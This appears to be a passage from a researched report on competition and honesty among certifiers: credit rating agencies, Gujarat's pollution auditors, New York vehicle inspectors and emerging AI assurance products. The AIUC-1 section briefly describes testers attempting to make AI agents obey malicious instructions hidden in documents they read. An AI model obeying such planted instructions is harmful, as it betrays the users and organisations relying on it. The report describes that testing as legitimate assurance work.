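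Becker and Milbourn also tested other explanations. Fitch had not grown faster in industries where borrowing was booming. Accounting data predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so the companies there were not harder to judge. Still, the sample included fewer than 200 defaults, and the result on rating levels is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

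S&P was itself the newcomer in rating insurers, a market it entered in the late 1980s. A.M. Best had been almost the only agency there for most of the twentieth century. S&P fully rated only 25 property and liability insurers in 1992, but more than 250 by the end of the decade. To compare the two agencies using a measure of insurers' health that came from neither, Doherty and colleagues estimated each insurer's chance of failing within a year. They based the estimate on 19 financial ratios, the insurer's size and its legal form, using data that included 217 observations of insurers that failed.

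From 1989 to 1998, insurers that bought an S&P rating were on average 56% less likely to fail than insurers that A.M. Best rated. Yet the two agencies' average ratings were similar, so S&P must have required more for the same grade. When both agencies rated an insurer, they agreed 57.7% of the time, S&P was harsher 38.3% of the time, and A.M. Best was harsher 4.0% of the time. After correcting for insurers' choice of whether to approach S&P, Doherty and colleagues estimated that S&P's standards were stricter by 0.43 of a grade on a four-grade scale.

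A.M. Best responded in 1992 by splitting its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+. The split was informative, since insurers rated A++ had an average failure risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.27% for those rated A+. Competition may not have been the only reason for the change, because A.M. Best had also faced criticism after a series of insurers failed.

Egan-Jones, the third newcomer, earned its fees from investors. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality …?* (Xia, 2014) examines how S&P's ratings of a company changed after Egan-Jones began to cover it. The sample contains 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011. Xia measured risk independently of the ratings, using a standard method that estimates a company's chance of default from its debts and share price. S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to that risk, according to the CFA Institute's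 2014 summary of the study. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades contained more new information.

S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Simple imitation would have led it to follow higher ratings too. S&P more likely feared looking careless if a company defaulted after another agency had given a public warning. Egan-Jones chose when to start covering each company, so other events could explain part of the change. Xia used several further tests to address this.

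The three newcomers had different effects largely because they served different customers. Companies already had ratings from S&P and Moody's, so many of them wanted a Fitch rating mainly if it would help them sell bonds. In July 2005, for example, a widely used bond index began classifying bonds by the middle of the three agencies' ratings instead of the lower of two. A company with one rating just above the investment-grade cutoff and one just below it could then avoid the junk category if Fitch rated it favourably. Becker and Milbourn prefer another explanation, that Fitch's growth threatened the future fees of S&P and Moody's, which left them with less to lose by damaging their reputations.

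No regulation required an insurer to buy a second rating. Strong insurers bought one to distinguish themselves from mediocre ones with the same A.M. Best grade, so a lenient rating would have been useless to them. These insurers tended to be large and to sell complicated policies to businesses, which care a great deal about whether an insurer can pay. Egan-Jones's subscribers wanted early warnings, and a company could not stop those warnings by taking its business elsewhere.

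*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers governments' ratings from 2000 to 2016, complicates this explanation. S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after Dominion did, even though Dominion seemed lenient. We therefore can't fully predict from customers' motives how established agencies will respond to a new rival.

### When a certifier prefers to be vague

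Economists have modelled several ways in which certification can fail. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that cannot lie but can choose how much to reveal. Sellers know the quality of their products, buyers do not, and the certifier can measure it perfectly. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and must then follow that rule. Buyers understand the rule and care only about a product's expected quality, not about how uncertain they are.

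Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. A monopoly certifier could certify every product whose seller pays, without saying how good it is. Buyers would then pay $50, the average value, for a certified product. If they assumed that an uncertified product was worthless, every seller would pay almost $50 for a certificate. The certifier would collect nearly the whole value of the market while giving buyers no information about quality.

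The certifier would earn much less by reporting exact quality. If it charged all sellers the same fee, the most profitable fee would be $25. Only sellers with products worth at least $50 would pay it, and uncertified products would sell for their average value of $25. Half of the sellers would pay, so the certifier would earn an average of $12.50 per product.

A rival can break this monopoly by offering exact reports for a small fee. Sellers of products worth more than $50 have a reason to switch. Once they leave, the average value of products with the vague certificate falls to $25, so sellers of products worth more than that want to switch too. This continues until buyers know the quality of almost everything, and competition drives fees towards zero.

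A.M. Best used several grades before S&P arrived, and some insurers did without a rating, so the monopoly part of Lizzeri's model does not fit it well. Doherty and colleagues explain the grades by assuming that buyers pay more when they are less uncertain about quality. The monopolist then gains by being more precise, and it reveals nearly everything if buyers value precision highly enough. But A.M. Best split its top grade after a stricter rival arrived, which is the kind of response we would expect from Lizzeri's model.

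### What a reputation is worth

A certifier that can lie has to weigh the gain from lying against the value of its reputation. Suppose a client offers a gain of *b* for one false certificate. The certifier earns fees of *f* a year and spends *c* a year on honest work, so its yearly margin is *f − c*. Let *d* be the value today of a dollar that it will receive next year. If *d* is 0.9, next year's dollar is worth 90 cents. If the lie comes out, which happens with probability *p*, all the certifier's clients leave permanently from next year. It would then lose

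d(f − c) + d²(f − c) + d³(f − c) + … = d(f − c)/(1 − d).

The certifier stays honest if the gain from the lie is no greater than the expected loss:

b ≤ p × d(f − c)/(1 − d).

The auditing example counted the other clients a dishonest firm might lose. This condition also depends on how long the firm would have kept those clients and how much it cares about later years.

| Yearly margin | Chance of exposure | Value of next year's dollar | Largest gain the certifier will refuse |
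|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.2 | $0.90 | $3.6 million |
| $0.2 million | 0.2 | $0.90 | $0.36 million |
| $0.2 million | 1 | $0.90 | $1.8 million |
| $2 million | 0.2 | $0.50 | $0.4 million |

If ten equal firms shared the $2 million margin, each would have $0.2 million, and a tenth of the gain would be enough to corrupt any of them. Making exposure certain would offset only part of the effect of the smaller margin. The last row could describe a manager who expects to leave soon and so cares much less about the firm's future. Lizzeri's competing certifiers, whose fees fall to zero, would have no margin to protect, so any bribe would tempt them if they were able to lie.

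The condition also helps explain the effects of Fitch and Egan-Jones. Fitch's growth reduced the future profits that S&P and Moody's could expect from each part of the market. Egan-Jones increased the chance that investors would notice an inflated rating, while taking few of S&P's paying clients. Exposure is often slow because many bonds mature ten or twenty years after an agency first rates them. If an agency values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, it values a dollar lost in ten years at only about 35 cents. Delay also weakened the deterrent effect of the breast implant judgments against TÜV Rheinland.

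### Why honesty could favour a monopoly

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, uses this reasoning to argue for a single certifier. In the model, a new producer offers one product in each period, and its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Buyers learn the quality only after they use the product. A certifier can measure it exactly at a cost of *c* per product, or take a bribe to certify the product as perfect without measuring it. Buyers always discover the lie after the sale and never trust that certifier again.

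If an honest certificate costs *f*, producers with quality below 2*f* don't buy one, and their products sell for *f*. A false certificate of perfect quality would raise the price to 1, so these producers would pay a bribe of up to 1 − *f*. If the certifier can enjoy the full value of the bribe, it stays honest when

1 − f ≤ d/(1 − d) × (1 − 2f)(f − c).

Here 1 − 2*f* is the chance that the next producer will buy an honest certificate, and *f − c* is the profit on each one. This is the earlier condition with a 100% chance of exposure.

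Suppose that measuring quality costs nothing and that a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. A single certifier can then stay honest at any fee between about 0.13 and 0.42. A lower fee makes its future business too small to protect, and a higher fee drives away too many honest clients. If two certifiers split the work equally, each would have half as much future profit to lose, but a dishonest producer could still offer either of them the same bribe. No fee would keep them both honest unless they valued next period's dollar at 92 cents or more.

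In Strausz's model, price competition ends with one certifier. Rivals cut their fees to the lowest level at which buyers can still trust a certifier, and at that level buyers can trust only a certifier that has the whole market. Honest certification is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply it more cheaply than several, even though measuring a product costs every firm the same. When certifiers care less about the future, honesty may require a higher fee than a monopolist would otherwise choose.

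This conclusion relies heavily on buyers being able to abandon a dishonest certifier, which they may be unable to do if the certifier is a monopolist and the law requires a certificate. The large credit rating agencies kept most of their business after 2008, and prosecutors were reluctant to put KPMG out of business. Becker and Milbourn cite a model by Hörner in which competition makes reputation more effective because customers can go elsewhere. Although a monopolist has more to lose if buyers leave, its position may make their leaving less likely.

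Strausz also assumes that buyers always discover lies and acknowledges that imperfect detection would require a more complicated theory. If buyers discovered only 20% of lies, even the single certifier in the example could not stay honest at any fee. A monopoly would still have the advantage of more future business, but that would not be enough to guarantee honesty.

Strausz argues from the model that American limits on selling consulting to audit clients may make auditors less honest, because the limits reduce the future profits an auditor would lose in a scandal. But the limits also reduce the bribe a client can offer, and the model does not establish which effect is larger.

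### Shopping among honest raters

Ratings can be too high even if no agency lies, as in the example of Tarn choosing among honest auditors. In a model by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), each agency makes an unbiased estimate of an asset's quality, with some random error. The issuer sees the estimates before it decides which to publish, and investors take the published rating at face value. The agencies nearly agree on simple assets, so the issuer gains little by choosing. It gains more when assets are complex, because the agencies disagree more, and when there are more agencies, because it has more ratings to choose from.

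The size of the bias is easy to calculate if the agencies' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. With two scores, the higher one equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, and the expected gap is 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations of an agency's error. The expected bias is half of that, 0.56 standard deviations. In general, for *n* scores it is

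n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where the integral runs over all values of *x*, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a score below *x*. For five scores this comes to 1.16 standard deviations, and for ten it is 1.54.

If a typical error is one step on the rating scale, an issuer that publishes the best of five ratings gains more than a full step on average. If the typical error is only a tenth of a step, the issuer gains about a tenth of a step. This is a reason to worry most about ratings shopping when tests are new and examiners disagree. Investors could correct for the bias if they knew that an issuer had approached five agencies, but they usually don't know how many ratings it has seen.

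Similar methods would reduce shopping, because the agencies' errors would tend to go in the same direction. If the correlation between the errors is 0.75, the bias from choosing the highest of five ratings falls by half, to 0.58 standard deviations. But the average of the five ratings becomes less reliable, since all the agencies may miss the same fault.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model both ratings shopping by issuers and lying by agencies. An agency has imperfect information about an investment and can report that a bad one is good, but it loses future profits if investors catch it. The issuer pays only for a rating it decides to publish, and some investors trust published ratings without question. Agencies inflate ratings more when there are more trusting investors or when the risk of detection is lower. Two agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the issuer has a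 second chance to get a favourable rating.

Ratings shopping probably mattered much more for mortgage securities than for corporate bonds, where researchers have repeatedly looked for it and found little. Becker and Milbourn did find that bonds with a Fitch rating had slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's, perhaps because disappointed companies wanted a third opinion. But the companies could not suppress the first two ratings.

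### Whether investors should pay again

*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared corporate ratings from Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with those of three issuer-paid agencies and found no general advantage for either model. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones could still improve S&P's ratings without producing better ones itself, because a second opinion from an agency with different customers makes some mistakes harder to ignore.

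Investor-paid agencies also still have the problem that photocopiers made worse, which is that investors can benefit from ratings without paying for them. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings, but this free-riding stops them from dominating the market. In China, where several companies with top ratings have defaulted, agencies were testing investor-paid ratings in August 2025. *China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (Caixin Global, 2025) reports that simple summaries will remain free while the full analyses are likely to become paid products. That may bring in some money, but investors who need only the grade will have little reason to subscribe.

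Stahl and Strausz (2017) offer an argument for letting sellers pay. If a seller could have bought a certificate and did not, buyers can infer that it may be hiding poor quality. They can't infer anything about the product from a missing certificate when buyers are the ones who pay. This advantage disappears if sellers can secretly collect several verdicts and publish the best.

A third possibility is to let issuers keep paying but take away their choice of agency. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system in which an independent board would assign agencies to rate mortgage and other structured securities. The SEC delivered its report in December 2012 (listed in its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*) but never introduced the system.

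## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and vehicle inspectors in New York

The Indian state of Gujarat has tried a system close to one that the SEC studied for credit ratings but never introduced. In an experiment that began in 2009, researchers working with the state's environmental regulator chose the auditors for about half of the participating factories. Engineering colleges repeated some of the auditors' measurements, which made the experiment an unusually direct test of rigor. In New York State, other researchers used millions of car inspections to study how inspectors behave when customers can easily go elsewhere.

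### Audits that cost less than the tests they required

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory in the experiment hired and paid a private auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and report to both the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

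The rules looked strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications, and the regulator had to recertify them every two years. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

Judging by their prices, many auditors didn't do the work. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. Auditors and factories also told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

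At factories under the old system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of the factories, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

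*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 audit firms and found that some were nonetheless roughly unbiased, while the worst greatly under-reported pollution. The more accurate firms seem to have charged more, perhaps because cleaner factories hired them to reassure the regulator, much as strong insurers bought S&P's stricter ratings. This pattern is uncertain because the study covered only 17 firms.

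### Four changes at 473 factories

The experiment covered all 473 factories that needed a private audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.

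The colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods. Auditors knew how likely a recheck was, but in the first year they faced no stated penalty for a poor result.

In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, measured by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

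False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. The auditors were still not entirely honest, as they reported 39% of factories just below the limit for particles, while the colleges found 14% there.

Factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

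This is probably because factories slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The size of the pollution reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because other samples from the same factories were also very dirty.

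### Which change deserves the credit

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. Some comparisons still help narrow down the explanation.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had chosen them. The result therefore can't be explained by the experiment attracting firms that were more honest. The extra income alone can't explain it either, since a firm could have spent that money on better tests for all its clients.

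Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution had been falling at factories under the new system, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, though, and they also showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been, so some auditors may have responded to this feedback as well as to the money.

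The evidence on rechecks is weaker. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors whose clients had recently been rechecked in this way reported more accurately at other factories under the old system.

There is no separate evidence of this kind for random assignment or central payment. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depended on the others to work. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still skip the tests. Without random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still attract clients, even with rechecks. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

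### After the experiment

The reform became permanent policy. In 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and it put them into practice in January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019). J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. Factories still pay for the audits, but they have much less power over auditors than before because the fee is fixed and they cannot choose who audits them. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL mentions bonuses for accuracy in its account of the permanent scheme.

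India's national audit rules, adopted in August 2025, also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority, which could undermine auditors' credibility.

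It is less clear whether Gujarat's audits have stayed accurate, because nobody appears to have published a new comparison of auditors' readings with independent ones. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could fade if the people rechecking the readings began to collude with auditors, and a two-year experiment might not reveal that.

### A pass from the garage next door

New York licenses private garages and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. During the period that *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers, the state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage earned little from the test, but a loyal customer could bring in thousands of dollars of repairs.

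The researchers used about 28 million tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They measured each station's local competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. They then compared pass rates, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for neighbourhood and year.

Each additional nearby station raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points on average, and the first competitor raised it by roughly three times as much. Since about 7% of cars failed, the average effect was that slightly more than 1% of the cars that would have failed passed instead. Competition accounted for about 39,000 extra passes over four years.

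Stations had a good reason to be lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, and stations with more competitors were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

Cars in areas with more competition might also pass more often for innocent reasons, so the researchers looked at how inspectors could cheat. The test relies on the car's computer, which stores records of faults. A mechanic can erase these records just before the test, but the car must then be driven for a while before all of the computer's checks are ready again. The rules let cars from 2000 or earlier take the test with two checks unready, and newer cars with only one. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars, for which this trick was easier, and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

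Competition also made no difference at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, or for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. All of these results together are hard to explain unless stations were cheating. But Bennett and colleagues do not claim definite proof of cause and effect, because stations choose where to open.

New stations responded more strongly to competitors than established ones did, and the researchers describe them as leading a "race to the bottom". But they estimate that with no competitors nearby, a new station passed 0.96 percentage points fewer cars than an established one, and that each competitor narrowed the gap by 0.22 points. A new station would therefore need five nearby competitors to become the more lenient of the two. About 94% of all stations had fewer than five, so the result is a weak argument for keeping newcomers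 out.

### Whether fixed prices cause leniency

Bennett and colleagues suggest that price controls make the problem worse. A station that can't offer a cheaper test has to attract customers some other way, and many customers mainly want to pass. This is plausible, but every station in New York had a fixed price, so the data cannot show what would have happened if stations had set their own. The researchers compared stations on either side of the boundary between the $27 and $11 areas and found no clear difference in the effect of competition.

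Swedish evidence suggests that letting stations set their own prices would not solve the problem. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) studied 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015, using methods meant to separate the effect of competition from other local differences. It found that inspectors were more lenient where competition was strong, even though Sweden had designed the market to discourage leniency. *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market* (Habte, 2018) found that car owners responded to price differences, so stations could have competed on price instead.

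Gujarat's auditors also set their own prices under the old system. They competed by charging less than a proper audit cost, which encouraged them to skip the tests. Under the new system, the fee was fixed and auditors reported much more honestly. A fixed price may well encourage leniency when the client chooses the inspector, but when someone else chooses, a fixed price high enough to pay for the work can protect the inspector from pressure to skip parts of it.

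### Experience, familiarity and who pays for factory audits

Inspecting a factory takes more judgement than plugging a cable into a car. Many international brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on safety, working hours and child labour. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. One large auditing company carried out all of them, so the differences the paper found were between teams within the same company.

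Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand buying its goods did. The history of the first ship inspectors would lead us to expect this. The brand wants to know about a locked fire exit before a disaster damages its reputation, while the supplier wants to keep the brand's orders.

Teams also reported fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look at the same problems again and may become friendly with managers. Frequent rotation probably suits factory audits better than company audits. Audits of Italian companies were worse at first after a change of auditor, but a large company's accounts take much longer to learn than a factory's layout.

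Less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer violations, as did all-male teams. The researchers had no independent count of violations at each factory to check these reports against, whereas in Gujarat they had the colleges' measurements. The less experienced teams probably missed some violations, because nervous beginners who wrote down every trivial fault would have produced longer lists. Rotation should therefore replace one experienced auditor with another, which is difficult in a field with few of them.

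### When the right answer is uncertain

Rechecks worked in Gujarat because auditors and colleges agreed on how to measure pollution. Honest readings taken on different days could differ, but the differences largely averaged out over many samples. Some AI audits could work the same way. If Tarn promises that only ten employees can handle its model's weights, a second auditor can read the same access logs and should reach the same answer.

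Testing what the model can do is harder. In one way a model is easier to recheck than a factory, because a second evaluator can test exactly the same version months later, but the result depends on how well the evaluator gets the model to perform. Suppose the usual method gets Tarn's model to complete 12 of the 40 hacking tasks, while an evaluator with a better method gets it to complete 20. A checker who uses the usual method will also get 12. Under Gujarat's bonus scheme, the evaluator who reported 12 would earn the bonus and the one who found the greater danger would lose money. The scheme would reward evaluators for agreeing with the checker rather than for being accurate, which would discourage new methods.

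This problem is less serious when an evaluator finds that a model can do something. The evaluator who got 20 can show the checker how the model completed the eight extra tasks, and the checker can try to repeat them. But if two evaluators both fail to get a dangerous result, they may have missed the same method. In Gujarat, by contrast, a college could check a low pollution reading as easily as a high one.

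Random assignment and central payment depend less on a settled method. They stop clients from rewarding leniency whatever method the examiner uses, and models of shopping suggest that clients gain most from choosing their examiner when honest examiners disagree. But random assignment works best if examiners are roughly interchangeable. Gujarat's auditors followed a standard procedure, whereas if three AI evaluators use different methods, Tarn's result will depend partly on which one it is assigned.

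Leniency would also be harder to detect in a small market. Having one competitor rather than none raised pass rates at New York stations by about 0.27 percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require roughly 140,000 tests at stations with a competitor and as many at stations without one. A few dozen AI assessments a year could reveal misreporting as common as Gujarat's, but only if someone could check the assessors' findings.

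Accurate reports alone may not change a company's behaviour either. Gujarat's dirtiest factories reduced their pollution because the regulator could compare a reading with a legal limit and cut off their electricity. Tarn would have much less reason to respond to an accurate score if nobody had decided how many completed tasks out of 40 were too many.

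## Assurance of everyday AI products and company procedures

A hospital that buys software for drafting clinic letters wants to know whether the software invents symptoms or leaks patient records. It rarely needs to know how many hacking tasks the underlying model can complete. Its purchasing department also wants a document for the file, and several kinds of company sell such documents.

### Counting the suppliers

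The UK government has published some of the most detailed figures on this market, but they depend heavily on what counts as an AI assurance firm. It estimates that the 524 companies it counted in Britain employed about 12,500 people in 2024, an average of 24 each, and added about £1.01 billion to the economy. Its roadmap also gives a figure of 161 UK-based firms, without explaining the difference. Foreign companies that sell in Britain may account for some of the gap.

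Both figures cover more than third-party assurers. The government's market study of November 2024 found only 84 specialists among the 524. The rest included large consultancies and AI developers that sell tools for checking AI. The roadmap calls third-party assurers a relatively small part of the market. It also suggests the whole market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption disappear, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

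One group of entrants is accounting firms, which already sell opinions on other companies' controls. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* lists services that range from testing a model's accuracy to formal attestation. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* advertises an AI Risk Report, which the firm prepares under the standards of the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. EY has been extending its assurance services to cover AI systems from development to retirement, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and has its own framework for what to do when an audit client uses AI. In Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*, CPA Canada acknowledged that many other firms were still only exploring the idea in 2025.

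Smaller firms that specialise in security and compliance moved early. In September 2024, Schellman, one of the 50 largest American accounting firms, became the first certifier that the accreditor ANAB recognised for AI management systems. Sensiba followed in May 2025. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that Aprio, another accounting firm, entered the market in July 2026.

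SGS, Bureau Veritas and other testing, inspection and certification (TIC) companies certify AI management systems alongside their older lines of work. Several TÜV companies share a joint venture, TÜV AI.Lab, that develops tests. BSI, which is both Britain's standards body and a large certifier, sells a service that examines a client's algorithms and data using an international standard for measuring bias.

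Specialist start-ups such as Holistic AI and BABL AI audit hiring software for bias, as New York City has required since 2023. Other start-ups sell testing software that companies run themselves. Such self-testing isn't third-party assurance under a strict definition, because no outsider examines anything, but outside assurers often use the same tools.

Nobody dominates this mixture yet. The government found that assurers have trouble hiring people who know both AI and auditing, and mostly train their own staff. It considered accrediting firms or certifying their methods, but decided to start with a profession for individual assurers because the methods are still unsettled. Small firms would also struggle to afford certification.

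### A certificate for good procedures

The certificate that Tarn's hospital customer wanted is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. It requires a company to write an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, and assess how its systems could harm people. The company then goes through a list of 38 controls, such as recording where its training data came from, and justifies any that it leaves out. The certifier first reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company follows its procedures. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier returns every year.

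The certifier does not test the model, and the standard sets no maximum error rate. Tarn could record that its software invents a symptom in one letter out of 50, decide that doctors will catch the mistakes, and keep its certificate. Tarn also chooses the certificate's scope, which could include the team that sells to hospitals and leave out the team that trains the model. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assurance, but the warning applies to Schellman's own certificates too.

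ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, requires their auditors to understand AI as well as management systems, and it governs how long an audit must take based on the client's size and use of AI. A minimum audit time limits the kind of price competition that led Gujarat's auditors to skip their tests. But ISO published the standard only in July 2025, about ten months after the first ANAB accreditation, so the earliest certificates were issued under more general rules.

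### Quarterly attacks on an AI agent

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a product that tests the AI as well as the company. The AICPA's partner is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the partners' claim that this is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The product is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the full launch is expected in early 2027.

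One half is a SOC 2 report, an accountant's opinion on the controls that protect customers' data. For example, the accountant might check that Tarn cancels the passwords of employees who leave. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Either type must cover security, but Tarn can choose whether to include privacy. The AICPA insists that a SOC 2 report is not a certification, but buyers often treat it as one. The report may list controls that failed, which a hospital won't see if it only asks whether Tarn "has SOC 2".

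The AICPA is also revising the criteria for these reports. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments, so the joint product may launch just as the criteria for half of it are changing.

The other half is certification against AIUC-1, a standard for how agents behave. Testers try to make the agent invent facts, produce harmful content or obey malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads. KPMG had one of its own products, aIQ Capture, certified in August after more than 900 such tests (KPMG, 2026). Fieldguide, a certified company that sells AI software to auditors, says a certified agent faces new tests every quarter and full recertification every year. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, much more often than ISO revises its standards. These frequent revisions are a real innovation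 if they add attacks that catch new faults.

Even if an agent passes all 900 tests, and the tests are a random sample of the requests it will receive, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.33% (3/900) at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 requests a month would fail about 330 times. If the tests cover nine kinds of failure with 100 tests each, the rate for any one kind could be as high as 3%. Attackers also look for requests that make the agent fail, so a random sample can understate how often they will succeed.

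The certificate covers only a named product, so KPMG's does not cover the firm's other AI systems. A certificate can also become outdated between tests. If Tarn replaces the model behind its agent the day after a quarterly test, the hospital could rely on results for the old model for almost three months.

AIUC does several jobs that the ISO system splits among different bodies. It led the writing of the standard, runs the technical tests, and accredits the auditors who do the rest. Schellman was the first such auditor, and Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation in November. AIUC also sells insurance. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's early investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models many agents use.

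Insurance could make AIUC more careful, much as it did for the first ship inspectors, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself rather than passing to other insurers. It also depends on whether certified companies buy the insurance, since AIUC would lose little directly when an uninsured agent fails.

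Some of the companies certified so far, such as KPMG and Fieldguide, have an unusual reason to want a strict test because they sell to people who care about audits. Demand may change if large buyers start to require AIUC-1 from every supplier. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now lists the certificates in a public registry, which makes a forged one easy to spot. But the registry lists only companies that passed, so readers can't see which ones failed or withdrew.

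### What cheap security reports suggest

SOC 2 reports are an existing example of a document that almost every supplier needs. Large companies usually require one before they buy software, so a start-up may be unable to close its first big sale without it. The start-up wants the report quickly and cheaply, and has little reason to pay extra for an auditor who finds more problems.

The supply of SOC 2 reports is fragmented. Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, searched 24,041 of the AICPA's peer review records and identified 261 firms that issue them. If these firms had equal market shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 38. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells software for preparing SOC 2 reports, but the count is useful because few others exist.

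Much of the work is now done with such software. A platform connects to the client's cloud accounts, collects evidence that controls are in place, supplies template policies and often introduces the client to an auditor. Automation can make an audit better, since a program can check every employee's password settings where a person would check a sample of 25. But an auditor who gets clients this way depends on the platform for both evidence and business. Suppose an auditor has 50 equal clients and one platform introduced 40 of them. Each client provides only 2% of the auditor's fees, far below the level usually treated as a threat to independence, but the platform influences 80% of those fees.

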